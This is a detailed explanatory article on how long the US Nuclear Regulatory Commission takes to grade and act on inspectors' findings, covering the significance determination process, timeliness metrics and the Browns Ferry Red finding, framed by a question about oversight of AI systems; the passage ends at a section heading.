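# How long the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes to act on an inspector's finding, and what that delay would mean for halting an AI system

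## From an inspector's observation to a colour and a response

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's civilian nuclear power reactors and inspects them for as long as they run. Since 2000 it has used the Reactor Oversight Process to inspect operating reactors, grade the faults that inspectors find and decide how closely to watch each plant afterwards. The company that holds the licence to operate a reactor, called the licensee, is primarily responsible for the plant's safety, and the NRC checks that it meets that responsibility.

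Much of that checking happens at the plant. Resident inspectors are NRC employees who work there permanently and report to one of the agency's regional offices. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs and watch maintenance and tests, so they may see a fault within hours. The NRC's formal judgement of that fault comes much later, as does most of what follows from the judgement. Anyone who wanted to place permanent outside assessors in an AI company on the same model would need to know how soon someone must act after an assessor notices a fault.

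### What an inspector can do on the spot

Suppose a resident inspector finds that a safety pump would not start if the plant needed it. The inspector does not operate the controls and has no personal authority to order the reactor shut down. The inspector can immediately tell people about the problem, first the operators on shift, who may not know the pump has failed, and then the inspector's branch chief in the regional office, who is responsible for a small group of plants.

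The inspector's talk with the operators is usually what leads to any physical change at the plant. Once the operators know that the pump is out, their technical specifications, which are conditions of the licence, may oblige them to restore it or shut down within a stated number of hours. The call to the region brings in managers who can press the licensee harder and, in extreme cases, start work on an order. Neither conversation has to wait for the finding to be graded. Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual chapter on judging a plant's performance, resident inspectors and branch chiefs monitor their plants continuously, and the chapter does not restrict the agency from taking any other action that the Atomic Energy Act allows.

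The grading runs alongside all this, at its own pace.

### From an observation to a finding

The NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026) first classes the dead pump as an "issue of concern", a well-defined observation that may affect safety or security and may deserve more work. The inspector then decides whether the issue involves a performance deficiency. It does if the issue resulted from the licensee's failure to meet a requirement or standard, including one it set for itself, and if the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause, and so should have prevented the issue.

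A pump failure caused only by bad luck does not meet this test and never receives a colour, however important the pump was to the plant. The NRC calls the failed pump a "degraded condition" and uses "performance deficiency" for whatever the licensee did poorly that led to it. The *Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives the example of failing to develop an adequate maintenance procedure. Inspectors can identify the deficiency using reasonable judgement, without a full root-cause investigation.

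Some issues drop out or stall here. If the inspector lacks the information to say whether there is a deficiency, the issue stays open as an "unresolved item". If the question depends on an ambiguous licensing document, and the answer could not be more serious than the lowest colour, the staff can drop it as a poor use of their time. Once the direct inspection work is over, the inspector's managers must review each open issue every week and consider whether it is still worth pursuing.

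The NRC then screens out minor deficiencies, which are not findings and receive no colour. A deficiency that is "more than minor" becomes a finding, which the NRC documents and grades Green, White, Yellow or Red in rising order of safety significance.

The agency rewrote this screen in response to the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which Congress told it to look for improvements to its oversight, and an executive order of May 2025 directing it to cut unnecessary burdens. The commissioners approved the staff's proposal on 25 March 2026, and the new criteria took effect on 18 May. Previously, inspectors used general guidance in the chapter on issue screening, which left much to their own judgement. The new criteria are specific questions, with numbers in places, and are in the appendices that inspectors use for grading, one for each type of safety issue.

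Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's briefing for licensees, describes some of the screening criteria. A deficiency is minor if the safety system stayed able to do its job throughout, without any repair or new analysis. It is a Green finding if the system kept its function only with the help of repairs, temporary measures or a new calculation. A finding is also Green if equipment that protects the plant against earthquakes, floods or severe weather was degraded for between 24 hours and 14 days. Staff who think the screening has misclassified an issue can depart from the result only if a review board agrees on a different path and the director of reactor oversight at headquarters approves.

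The NRC says it made the May change for consistency and that the change moved only the line between minor and Green. That seems right for May. In August, however, the agency added the new screen to the rules on workers' radiation doses. According to the NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026), it also removed two conditions from the list of thresholds for a greater-than-Green finding (White, Yellow or Red). One of them was a "substantial potential for overexposure". Both conditions now serve only as signs that a deficiency is more than minor. A few days later the agency added the screen to the rules on public radiation doses (NRC's *Change Notice 26-036*, 2026). These changes complicate any measurement of the NRC's delays, because an issue screened as minor never gets a final colour and so has no interval to measure. The agency could appear quicker or slower merely because different issues enter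 its record.

### The colours, and a failed pump

The inspector normally does the first grading, using a set of screening questions for the relevant "cornerstone", one of seven areas that include events that could start an accident, the systems that would limit one, the barriers that hold radioactive material in, and emergency preparedness. Most findings are graded Green and go no further. If a finding does not screen as Green, managers consider calling an inspection finding review board, which decides exactly what the deficiency was, which rule the licensee may have broken, who will do the analysis, and when it is due. The manager who chairs the board then speaks for the NRC to the licensee's senior managers until the case closes.

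A senior reactor analyst, a specialist in probabilistic risk assessment, does the analysis. The risk model combines the frequency of problems at the plant, such as a loss of outside power, with the chances that safety equipment fails or operators err. It then adds up the combinations that end with damage to the reactor's core, which gives a core damage frequency per year. The analyst calculates this frequency for the plant as it should have been and again with the pump not working, and the colour is based on the difference. A second qualified analyst reviews the work.

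The NRC sets the thresholds below. It also has a parallel scale, ten times stricter, for the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity.

| Colour | Added core damage frequency, per year | Added large early release frequency, per year | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 1 in 1,000,000 | up to 1 in 10,000,000 | very low |
| White | above Green, up to 1 in 100,000 | above Green, up to 1 in 1,000,000 | low |
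| Yellow | above White, up to 1 in 10,000 | above White, up to 1 in 100,000 | moderate |
| Red | above 1 in 10,000 | above 1 in 100,000 | high |

Time enters through what the agency calls the exposure time, the period for which the equipment could not do what the risk model credits it with doing. In its simplest form the sum is:

added risk = (rise in yearly core damage frequency while the equipment is out) × (days out ÷ 365)

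If the dead pump raises the core damage frequency by 1 in 10,000 per year and was dead for 60 days, the result is 0.0001 × 60 ÷ 365, or about 1.6 in 100,000, which is Yellow. At 30 days it would be about 0.8 in 100,000, which is White. For this pump, the colour changes from Green to White at a little over three and a half days and from White to Yellow at 36.5 days. A full year gives exactly 1 in 10,000, which is still Yellow because Red begins above that figure. Repair time counts towards the total if the pump could not work during the repair. Nobody may have noticed the day the pump stopped being able to run, and in this example a disagreement of a few weeks about that date is enough to change the colour.

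The colour measures how much extra risk the plant ran over a period that has usually ended by the time anyone does the calculation. If the licensee repaired the pump in the spring after 60 days out of service, the finding is Yellow in the autumn, when the pump is working. If the pump failed yesterday and is still broken, one day's exposure adds about 0.3 in a million, which is Green, although the reactor is running at the same heightened risk as it would on the sixtieth day. A more severe fault can get a lower colour if it is brief. If a failure raises the core damage frequency by 1 in 100 per year, a hundred times as much as the pump failure, and the operators correct it within an hour, the result is about 1.1 in a million, barely White, even though the plant was in far more danger during that hour than it ever was with the broken pump.

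One aim of the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) is to find the causes of declining performance before the decline brings undue risk. A record of accumulated exposure, traced to something the licensee did badly, suits that purpose, but it is a poor guide to whether a reactor should be running at a given moment. The NRC does not use it as one. When something happens at a plant, the staff make a separate, quicker estimate of the risk to decide how to respond, and the NRC warns that this estimate was not designed to produce a colour.

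Failures in security or emergency planning mostly have no meaningful core damage frequency, so inspectors grade them by fixed criteria instead of this kind of calculation. When no tool fits a finding, the staff can ask permission to judge it qualitatively.

### The panel, the letters and the licensee's reply

The NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026) gives the decision to issue a White, Yellow or Red finding to a panel of four voting managers. They are the sponsor of the case, usually from the region, and one manager each from the headquarters division that runs reactor oversight, the technical division with expertise in the subject (for a pump, the risk analysts' division) and the Office of Enforcement. They vote on the colour and any violation together. The panel works by consensus, meaning that every member can at least accept the result. If they cannot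 agree, they meet again, and if that fails, the case goes to more senior managers. Yellow and Red always need a meeting, but for a straightforward White the sponsor can get the panel's decision by email if all four consent.

This first decision is only preliminary. If the inspection report is due before the panel has met, it goes out with the significance "to be determined", so the public can learn of a finding before it learns the colour. If the panel decides that a finding is worse than Green but cannot say how much worse, it issues a preliminary "greater than Green" without a colour, and the letter to the licensee must identify the information needed to decide the colour.

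The licensee can then reply in writing on the public record or ask for a regulatory conference, normally a public meeting where its engineers and the NRC's argue, very often about the assumptions in the risk model. Since the 2026 revision, according to Morgan Lewis, the NRC's lead manager can also make a "choice call" before sending a preliminary letter, letting the licensee either receive the letter and keep the right to respond, or give up the response and go directly to the final determination. Going directly can shorten the process by some weeks when the licensee has nothing to dispute.

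After a written reply or a conference, the staff review what the licensee has added and may keep or change the colour. A preliminary Yellow can end as Green. If the licensee does not respond and the case has not changed, a preliminary White, Yellow or Red becomes final. Either way, the NRC sends a final significance determination letter, aiming to do so within 255 days of the identification date, when its count starts. The licensee can still appeal, but the finding counts against the plant until the staff tell the licensee in writing that the colour has changed.

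### The action matrix

The NRC's response to a final colour depends on the action matrix, which has five columns and sets the level of attention a plant receives. The matrix combines the plant's findings with its performance indicators, which are statistics that licensees submit every quarter and that also have colours. The NRC rewrote the conditions for entering columns 2, 3 and 4 in May 2026. The table gives the new conditions, and its last column gives the number of reactors in each category in the most recent annual assessment, which the NRC (2026) published in March and which covers 2025.

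| Column | What puts a plant there | Inspection beyond the ordinary programme | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | all inputs Green, or White findings that the licensee identified itself | none | 90 |
| 2. Regulatory response | other White inputs | procedure 95001: review of the licensee's analysis of causes | 5 |
| 3. Degraded performance | one Yellow | procedure 95002: the same, plus the NRC's own check on how far the problem extends | 0 |
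| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | more than one Yellow, or one Red | procedure 95003: a broad review that includes the plant's safety culture | 0 |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | the NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will operate safely | reactor shut by order; special oversight until restart | 0 |

The five in column 2 were Hope Creek in New Jersey, South Texas Project Unit 2, V. C. Summer in South Carolina, and both units at Watts Bar in Tennessee. The total of 95 includes Palisades in Michigan, which had regained its operational status but had not yet restarted. These counts predate the new conditions, and the comparison is not quite exact. Under the present wording, White inputs alone cannot move a plant beyond column 2, however many it has. A White finding that the licensee identified itself leaves the plant in column 1, where inspectors review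 the licensee's analysis as one of their routine samples. Presumably the NRC hopes that licensees will look harder for their own faults. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) attributes the treatment of these findings to a decision by the commissioners.

A reactor is required to shut down only in column 5. A plant in column 4, even one with a Red finding, may keep running while it writes an improvement plan and the NRC inspects. The NRC must issue a confirmatory action letter, which records what the licensee has agreed to do, and the plant stays in column 4 until it has met the letter's terms. The NRC may also issue an order, up to and including a shutdown, but does not have to. A plant would normally go through column 4 and its large inspection before the NRC considers column 5, though this is not required.

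A finding also enters the matrix only once its colour is final and the licensee has been told, and the NRC then backdates it. In one NRC example, inspectors tell a licensee in March about a possible greater-than-Green finding, and the agency settles on Yellow near the end of June. The finding counts from 1 January. An earlier Yellow, closed in the middle of the first quarter, was still open on that date, so the two overlap and the plant belongs in column 4 from the start of the year. Backdating determines which findings count together, but it does not bring the 95003 inspection forward, because the staff cannot schedule that until they know the second finding's colour. A finding stays in the matrix until the supplemental inspection, the extra inspection that the column calls for, has met all its objectives, even if the licensee repaired the equipment long before.

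### Violations, severity levels and fines

A colour is a grade and carries no legal penalty. But a performance deficiency is very often also a breach of an NRC requirement, and the panel deals with the breach at the same meeting. The preliminary letter describes it as an apparent violation. If the final colour is White, Yellow or Red, the NRC sends the licensee a notice of violation, which formally states the requirement it broke, and the licensee normally has to reply in writing with the cause and the remedy. If the finding is Green, the NRC usually records a "non-cited violation" and leaves the licensee to correct the breach through its own programme. If the licensee fell short only of its own standard, the finding gets a colour but there is no violation.

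Colours do not suit every violation. A licensee's false statement to an inspector may add nothing measurable to the core damage frequency, but the inspection system depends on licensees telling the truth. So the NRC grades some violations by severity level instead, from IV, the least serious that it pursues, to I, the most serious. It does this for wilful violations, for those that obstruct its work (incomplete or inaccurate information, failure to report, changes made without the required prior approval) and for those with actual safety consequences, such as a release of radiation above the legal limit or a damaged core. The NRC calls this traditional enforcement because it predates the colours.

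A coloured finding normally brings no civil penalty, but the NRC considers one for a violation at severity level III and ordinarily imposes one at levels II and I. The agency uses the term "escalated enforcement" for civil penalties, orders and notices of violation for the more serious breaches.

Both routes can apply to the same case, as when a neglected pump turns out to have a falsified maintenance record. An inspector may flag a possible wilful act but cannot decide whether it was wilful. The NRC's Office of Investigations has to establish the facts, and NRC lawyers then make the legal determination. Under current NRC directions, if the underlying deficiency would be minor or Green, the staff by default pursue only the violation and do not assign a colour. If it might be White or worse, the four voting managers choose whether to pursue the violation, the colour or both. When they choose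 both, the staff have to coordinate the grading with the investigation to avoid compromising it, which sometimes means waiting for the investigators to finish.

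## The NRC's deadlines and how often it meets them

An investigation into a possible wilful act is one of the things that can delay a finding's colour rating, and the NRC plans for a slow process. It has set time goals for its staff and scores itself on most of them in a yearly self-assessment. If the NRC misses a goal, the finding still stands and counts against the plant once the letter arrives.

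### Five goals

The NRC's main goal is to send the final letter within 255 days of the identification date. According to its *Calendar Year 2022 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report*, that date can be the day the NRC raised the issue with the licensee, the day the deficiency became apparent through an event such as a pump failing to start, or the day the licensee recorded the resulting condition in its fault-tracking system. The other goals cover parts of the same period or what comes after it. Three of them start or stop at an exit meeting, where inspectors present their results to the licensee at the end of an inspection.

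| Goal | Count starts | Count stops | How the NRC uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | identification date | exit meeting | scored in 2018 and 2019, later an interim goal |
| 90 days | preliminary letter or report | final letter | scored until 2019, later a promise in preliminary letters |
| 255 days | identification date | final letter | scored since 2020 |
| 160 days | exit meeting | enforcement action | goal of the Office of Enforcement |
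| 180 days | licensee says it is ready | exit meeting of the supplemental inspection | scored throughout |

The first two goals add up to 210 days, which leaves 45 days between the exit meeting and the preliminary letter. The 90-day goal is meant to apply even if the licensee disputes the finding. In one preliminary letter, the NRC told a licensee that it intended to decide within 90 days, and that neither discussion nor written information from the licensee should affect the timing.

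Suppose a resident inspector tells the operators on 1 January that a safety pump has failed. The exit meeting should take place by 1 May. The final letter, which gives the finding's colour, is due by 13 September, so the preliminary letter has to go out by 15 June to give the licensee and the staff their 90 days. If the exit meeting takes place on 1 May, the deadline under the enforcement goal is 8 October, 25 days after the colour is due. One panel votes on the colour and the violation together, so a single letter sent in late September would be late for the colour but on time for enforcement.

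Suppose also that the finding is White and the licensee says it is ready for the supplemental inspection on the day the final letter arrives. The NRC can then finish that inspection as late as 12 March of the following year, 435 days after the inspector spoke to the operators, and still meet every goal. In practice the licensee has to analyse what went wrong before it is ready, and none of the five goals limits how long that takes.

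The NRC used to track a quicker step, the start of a reactive inspection, in which a team goes to a plant to look into an event. According to the NRC's *Calendar Year 2018 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Report*, the team had to hold its first meeting at the plant within 30 days of the decision to send it, and every team that year did. By 2020 the agency had dropped this measure.

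### The 90-day measure and the Inspector General's objection

For years the NRC judged how quickly it graded findings by the 90-day goal alone. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Significance Determination Process for Reactor Safety* (2016) found that the 90 days sometimes began only after the staff had done most of the work. Inspectors, risk analysts and branch chiefs could spend several months on the preliminary analysis before then. A finding that took eight months of preliminary analysis and another 80 days to finish would have met the goal.

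The auditors also found that nobody knew how much effort each step took. The NRC counted about 13,000 staff hours for the whole process in 2014, but branch chiefs and division directors did not charge their time to it and inspectors did so only sometimes. The NRC's own analysis suggested that the number of findings had fallen since 2001 while the total time spent on them had risen. Managers disagreed about what the 90 days meant. One thought inspectors and analysts should finish all the steps within them, while others thought the time should depend on how complicated the finding was. The NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended that the agency study the workflow and tell its staff clearly what it expected of them, and the agency's managers said they generally agreed.

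By then the NRC was already reviewing the process, which led it to pilot the 120-day goal to cover the early months. In 2017 it rated itself Red on the 120-day goal and Yellow on the 90-day goal, using the same colours it uses for findings. In 2018 it met both goals every time, but only two cases counted toward the 120-day goal and three toward the 90-day goal. In 2019, according to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations*, a single White finding at the Clinton plant in Illinois took longer than 90 days. That turned the 90-day rating Red, because the rating depended on the percentage finished on time and there were so few findings.

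From 2020 the agency reported a single measure, which allows 255 days from the identification date to the final letter. This meets the Inspector General's objection because it counts the months of preliminary analysis. The new measure also covers every finding that the NRC first sent to a licensee as potentially greater than Green, whatever its final colour, whereas the 90-day measure covered only findings that ended above Green.

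### The results

| Year of final letter | Final determinations | Over 255 days | Share over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2021 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 2022 | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| 2023 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| All four years | 33 | 11 | 33% |

Over the last three years, 8 of 29 were late. The 2021 figures come from the NRC's *Calendar Year 2021 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report*, and the 2023 figures come from the 2023 edition of that report.

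The NRC rated itself Yellow in all four years, although the share of late findings fell from three quarters to less than a fifth. The rating depends on the number of late findings, and four late findings would have made it Red. That number hardly changed while the total number of findings rose from 4 to 17. This looks like a real improvement, though one or two more or fewer late findings would change any year's share considerably.

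These cases are a small part of what inspectors find. The NRC issued 376 Green findings and seven above Green for 2022, according to its *Calendar Year 2022 Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations*. The agency is usually on time with more routine work. From 2020 to 2023 it issued 26 of its 2,065 inspection reports late and finished 21 of 22 supplemental inspections within the 180 days. Pandemic travel restrictions delayed the other one, at Clinton in 2021.

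The 255-day measure records only whether a finding was late, so a final letter on day 256 counts the same as one on day 500. A late case also enters the figures only when it closes. A year in which the staff closed nothing would therefore score perfectly, however old the open cases were. In February 2022, the NRC reported that four open or newly closed cases had already taken more than 255 days, and it warned that the year's rating would be Red if all four finished in 2022. Three did, and the fourth may well have been a finding at the Columbia plant in Washington State that has a 2021 case number and appears among the late findings for 2023.

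For 2024 and 2025 the commissioners let the staff suspend some of their self-assessment, including the yearly report to the commissioners, because the ADVANCE Act already required similar reviews. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) lists the five measures out of 17 that were not Green for 2025. The 255-day goal is not one of them, so it must have been Green. Two late findings were enough for Yellow in 2021, which suggests that there was at most one in 2025. The measures for completing routine inspections and for issuing inspection reports on time both went Red because of the government shutdown late in 2025. Aird, a branch chief at the NRC, expects both to recover in 2026.

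### Why another NRC count says 11 of 17

In December 2022 the staff finished a review of how long these cases took. It found that 11 of 17 findings had taken more than 255 days, a much worse result than in the yearly reports. The two sets of numbers are compatible because they count findings differently. The NRC says the review covered potentially greater-than-Green findings that had entered the grading process since the start of 2018, and left out several that the staff issued late in 2022, all of them on time. The yearly reports sort findings by the date of the final letter and apply the 255-day test only from 2020.

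The yearly reports show eight late findings from 2020 to 2022. The other three in the review's 11 must therefore have received their final letters in 2018 or 2019, when the NRC was still scoring the 120-day and 90-day goals separately. A finding could meet both of those and still overrun 255 days if the staff took more than 45 days between the exit meeting and the preliminary letter. (The table above also adds up to 11 late findings, but those are a different 11, three of them from 2023.)

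The review's figure fairly describes 2018 to mid-2022, when the NRC was normally late. In the yearly figures for 2022, the only late findings were three at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which received their final letters by 19 April.

### Where the time went

The staff found no single common cause. They listed the time needed to identify the performance deficiency, investigations outside the grading process, kinds of issues the NRC had never graded before, disagreement over how to read the grading flowcharts, and the time needed to review information from licensees.

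The flowcharts are a surprising item on that list, because fixed criteria ought to be quicker to apply than a risk calculation. But six of the 11 late findings were in security, emergency planning and radiation protection, where inspectors mainly use such criteria. One of the Davis-Besse cases was the first cyber security finding the NRC had finalised above Green, and staff said at a public meeting that its novelty may have contributed to the delay.

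The NRC took longer than its goal to decide a finding at Point Beach in Wisconsin about the transport of radioactive material. Staff disagreed about how serious the finding was because they read the procedure differently, and they knew the answer would affect a similar case then in progress. The NRC then rewrote that part of the guidance and changed how its panels escalate disagreements to more senior managers.

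At FitzPatrick in New York State, the NRC spent the time on long exchanges with the licensee, first about what the deficiency was and then about the risk. The licensee objected publicly in February 2021, received a White finding in April and contested the violation. The NRC revised the violations but kept the White finding. The 255 days exclude the time spent on the dispute after April.

Licensees can also cause delay by not providing enough information. The NRC attributes the late finding of 2023 at Browns Ferry in Alabama mainly to the licensee, which was slow to hand over evidence about the cause that the staff had requested early on. Without that evidence, inspectors could not settle on a suitable performance deficiency. Inspectors at V. C. Summer also struggled to identify one.

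In 2020 the NRC blamed two of its three late findings on reviews by other offices outside the oversight process, and the third on long internal discussions. It planned no changes to the programme, though it said it might revise the measure to allow for such reviews.

### Nine proposals and the industry's reply

During the review, the staff presented nine ideas at a public meeting in September 2022. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, replied in November with a letter, *NEI Comments on Significance Determination Process Timeliness* (Riti, 2022). The staff settled on five recommendations in December.

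| The staff's idea | The industry's reply | Among the final five? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the count while the Office of Investigations is at work | agreed, and wanted more grounds for pausing | yes, widened to any regulatory reason outside the oversight process |
| Lengthen the goal to 280 days | took no clear side | no |
| Require inspection finding review boards in every cornerstone | agreed | yes |
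| Discuss timing on the forms that boards and panels fill in | agreed, and suggested scoring only findings expected to finish on time | yes |
| Flag slow cases in the internal tracking tool | agreed | yes |
| Use a preliminary "greater than Green" without a colour to keep cases moving | disagreed | no |
| Remind staff to use the best information available at the time | agreed, but said complex cases may need more | yes |
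| Remind staff that a performance deficiency needs no root-cause analysis | agreed, and suggested starting the count later | no |
| Separate scored measures from interim goals in the guidance | agreed | no |

The 280-day figure is the sum of the 160-day enforcement goal and 120 days for the exit meeting. Adopting it would have removed the mismatch between the two deadlines by extending the stricter one. The staff left it out of their five final recommendations but kept the pause. By the end of 2023 they had carried out most of the recommendations, and the rest were due in 2024. If the pause is now in force, the Green rating for 2025 was based on an easier test than the earlier Yellow ratings.

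The first of the industry's two main arguments was that accuracy matters more than speed. Riti pointed to at least three cases since 2018 in which the NRC first judged a finding potentially greater than Green and then, after seeing the licensee's technical work, put it below White. According to the NRC's own figures, it made 16 final determinations from 2020 to 2022 on findings it had first issued as potentially greater than Green, and only 12 were still greater than Green. If the staff had confirmed every preliminary view, a quarter of those licensees would have faced extra inspection that the final grade did not justify.

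The staff may not have needed more than 255 days to get those cases right. In 2021 the only finding to end above Green was the White at FitzPatrick, so the other two must have ended no higher than Green. One of them, the Point Beach finding, was late, and the other finished on time.

The industry's second argument was that a delay in assigning a finding's colour does little harm because the plant is already safe. Riti wrote that in the cases the industry reviewed, licensees had promptly taken compensatory or interim corrective measures during the detailed analysis, and that the NRC could always send a special inspection if it had concerns. This is plausible, since the licensee's duty to fix a fault and the shutdown limits in its technical specifications don't depend on the colour. But the industry was judging its own members' conduct, and the NRC's yearly figures cannot confirm the claim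 because they contain no repair dates.

A prompt repair also fixes only the broken equipment. The finding's colour determines whether the NRC will send inspectors to check that the licensee understands why the equipment failed, and that inspection waits for the final letter. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Kolaczyk, 2022), written for the agency, reports that industry representatives at the September meeting said the NRC should take the time necessary to reach the right answer. The staff replied that, to be credible with the public, they must disclose potentially significant findings promptly.

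Two of the industry's suggestions would have made the measure much weaker. If the NRC scored only the findings it expected to finish on time, it could improve its score by expecting to finish fewer on time. The staff also told the meeting that they often cannot tell until late in a case that it will overrun.

The other suggestion was to start the count when the NRC issues the performance deficiency, so that the measure would not depend on how an issue was discovered. This has some merit, because if a licensee logs a fault and the NRC only later realises that poor work caused it, the staff lose days before they have anything to grade. But the change would bring back the problem the Inspector General found in 2016, since the count would again leave out work done before the NRC issued the deficiency. At Browns Ferry it would have hidden a delay that the NRC attributes to the licensee.

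### The time before and after the count

Even the full 255 days leave out the time before anyone notices a fault. If the pump had been dead for 60 days before the inspector found it, those days would affect the colour but not the NRC's count. A fault could go unnoticed for two years, get its final colour in 200 days and count as a success in the figures. The count also continues after the licensee has repaired the pump, so a late colour does not mean that the plant stayed broken.

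How long a fault goes unnoticed depends partly on how often someone checks for it. Resident inspectors do much of the checking, and the NRC has had trouble keeping their posts filled. By the agency's measure, average permanent staffing of these posts fell from 98.6% in 2018 to 95.4% in 2021, 93.3% in 2022 and 92.0% in 2023. It fell in 2023 even though the NRC had relaxed the measure that June, counting a temporary inspector after two weeks at a site instead of six.

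The region that covers much of the western and south-central United States fared worst in 2023, when nearly 60% of its resident inspector posts turned over. Arkansas Nuclear One had resident coverage for about 68.5% of the year. The NRC advertised the senior post there four times, twice with a 50% relocation incentive, and had few or no applicants each time. Coverage has since improved, with Aird reporting seven resident offices below 90% coverage in 2025, compared with 16 sites in 2023.

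In 2026 the NRC cut baseline inspection, the routine programme that every operating reactor receives whatever its record, by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. For comparison, the NRC's *Calendar Year 2020 Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations* puts the average for a two-unit site in 2020 at about 2,700 hours, although the pandemic kept three of the four regions from completing the programme that year.

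The cut came from the same review that produced the new test for minor issues. The staff argued that some inspections find little. According to Aird, they looked at what each inspection procedure had found, how much the area mattered to safety, what might go wrong if nobody inspected it, and what inspectors said in surveys. They also held several public meetings with the industry and others. If a procedure has found only trivial faults for years, the hours may well be better spent elsewhere.

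A procedure's past findings may be a poor guide to what happens once inspectors stop coming. Licensees may have kept an area in order because they expected a visit. Some faults, such as a failure in a pump that stands idle until an emergency, may also go unnoticed unless someone looks. For a fault that only an inspector would catch, the expected delay grows with the gap between visits. If the NRC had spread its 38% cut evenly, an area that used to get a visit every 12 months would now get one about every 19, and a fault arising at a random moment would wait nearly ten months on average instead of six. The staff did not intend an even cut, so the real effect should be smaller wherever they judged correctly. Licensees' own tests will also catch many faults first.

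The 255-day figures would not include that extra waiting. They might even improve, because the rating depends on how many findings are late, and inspecting less often would probably send fewer hard cases into the process.

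## Browns Ferry, 2010-2011: the gravest colour, on time, with the reactor running

A Red finding is the hardest test of the industry's argument that delay in assigning a colour does little harm because licensees repair faults promptly. The NRC issued one in May 2011 to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that runs the three-reactor Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. According to the Chattanooga Times Free Press article *Browns Ferry red flag will intensify scrutiny*, it was the fifth Red finding in a decade. The cause was a single valve at Unit 1, and the case is unrelated to the plant's late finding of 2023.

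### A valve that looked open

Unit 1 had just shut down for refuelling when its operators found the fault. TVA's *Licensee Event Report 50-259/2010-003, Revision 2* (2012) records that at 14:17 on 23 October 2010 they tried to start one of the two loops of the residual heat removal system, which carries away the heat that fuel still produces after shutdown. In an accident the same system injects cooling water into the reactor. Lights in the control room showed the loop's injection valve as open, but no water flowed, and the operators stopped the pump after 110 seconds. They had the other loop running by 14:33, and the reactor was in cold shutdown by 15:05.

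In this kind of valve, a motor drives a stem that raises and lowers a disc. The disc had come off the stem and wedged in the closed position, so the stem could move and the lights could change while the pipe stayed blocked. TVA's quarterly test relied on the same lights.

The plant's technical specifications allowed seven days to restore a failed loop. If the operators could not do so, they had 12 hours to reach hot shutdown and 36 hours to reach cold shutdown. Had they known of the failure at full power, they would have had eight and a half days to repair the valve or bring the reactor to cold shutdown. But nobody knew the valve had failed. Nobody had confirmed that it worked since 13 March 2009, and the NRC treated the loop as out of action for the 589 days after that date, although its own resident inspectors were at the plant throughout.

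### The repair and the restart

TVA repaired the valve in November 2010, before the NRC had issued even a preliminary finding. The reactor was still shut down on 17 November (Industrial Info Resources, *Browns Ferry Nuclear Unit Outage Extended for Repairs*, 2010), and NRC (2011) confirms that TVA made the repair before restarting it.

TVA blamed the failure on a manufacturing defect, undersized threads holding the disc to the stem assembly, and thought that the five other valves of the same design at Browns Ferry might all have it too. In early April 2011 it told the NRC that it had inspected the similar valves and verified that they could work, but on 29 April it said it was taking the corresponding valves apart to inspect them. All five were intact, and TVA welded reinforcements onto them so that the joint no longer depended on the threads. If nobody had opened them before April, which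 seems likely, TVA ran the plant through the winter without knowing for certain that they were sound.

| Date | Step | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2010 | operators find the valve blocked | 0 |
| November 2010 | TVA repairs the valve | 9 to 38 |
| 9 February 2011 | preliminary finding, "greater than Green" | 109 |
| 4 April 2011 | regulatory conference | 163 |
| 27 April 2011 | storms shut down all three reactors | 186 |
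| 9 May 2011 | final letter, Red | 198 |
| 20 May 2011 | Unit 1 returns to service | 209 |
| 8 June 2011 | TVA appeals | 228 |
| 16 August 2011 | NRC closes the appeal, still Red | 297 |
| 12 September 2011 | supplemental inspection begins | 324 |
| 24 May 2013 | NRC finishes its main inspection on site | 944 |
| 20 October 2014 | all three units return to normal oversight | 1,458 |

The NRC sent its final letter after 198 days, well under the 255 it now allows. The letter came 89 days after the preliminary finding, one day under the 90-day goal then in force.

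Unit 1 was shut down when the letter arrived, but not because of the valve. According to TVA's *Licensee Event Report 50-259/2011-001-00* (2011), Unit 1 was at full power on 27 April when tornadoes and high winds began to bring down the transmission lines around the plant. The reactors shut down automatically once the last of the main lines failed. Unit 1 returned to service on 20 May, 11 days after the Red letter, whose public part set no conditions on the restart.

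### Would the valve have opened?

At the April conference, TVA argued that there was no performance deficiency, because it could not reasonably have found a defect that had been hidden inside the valve since the plant was built. It also argued that the blocked valve would have opened in an emergency. NRC's *Final Significance Determination of a Red Finding* (2011) sets out both arguments and the agency's replies.

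TVA's case depended partly on showing that the valve had failed early, even though a longer failure usually means more risk. Water had flowed through the valve in March 2009. If the disc had already come loose by then, as TVA believed from a test in October 2008, the water must have lifted it without help from the stem, and would presumably have done so again in an accident. TVA also concluded from tests on a model that vibration from the pump would free a wedged disc within seven minutes, soon enough to cool the core after a fire.

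The NRC thought the valve could have failed at any time since its reassembly in June 2006. It found the 2008 test ambiguous because another valve, known to be intact, had given similar readings. It also pointed out that the seven-minute limit came from a single test under conditions that differed from those calculated for the plant, with air hammers instead of pressure pulses in water. In the two known cases where a disc at Browns Ferry had come off and stuck, in 1974 and 2010, it had not freed itself.

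The 2010 example is weak evidence against TVA because the operators had stopped the pump after 110 seconds. Workers later needed hydraulic jacks and heat to get the disc out, but TVA said further strokes of the stem had driven it deeper into its seat. Still, the NRC had good reason not to count on an emergency valve that might open by itself after several minutes.

### Why fire made it Red

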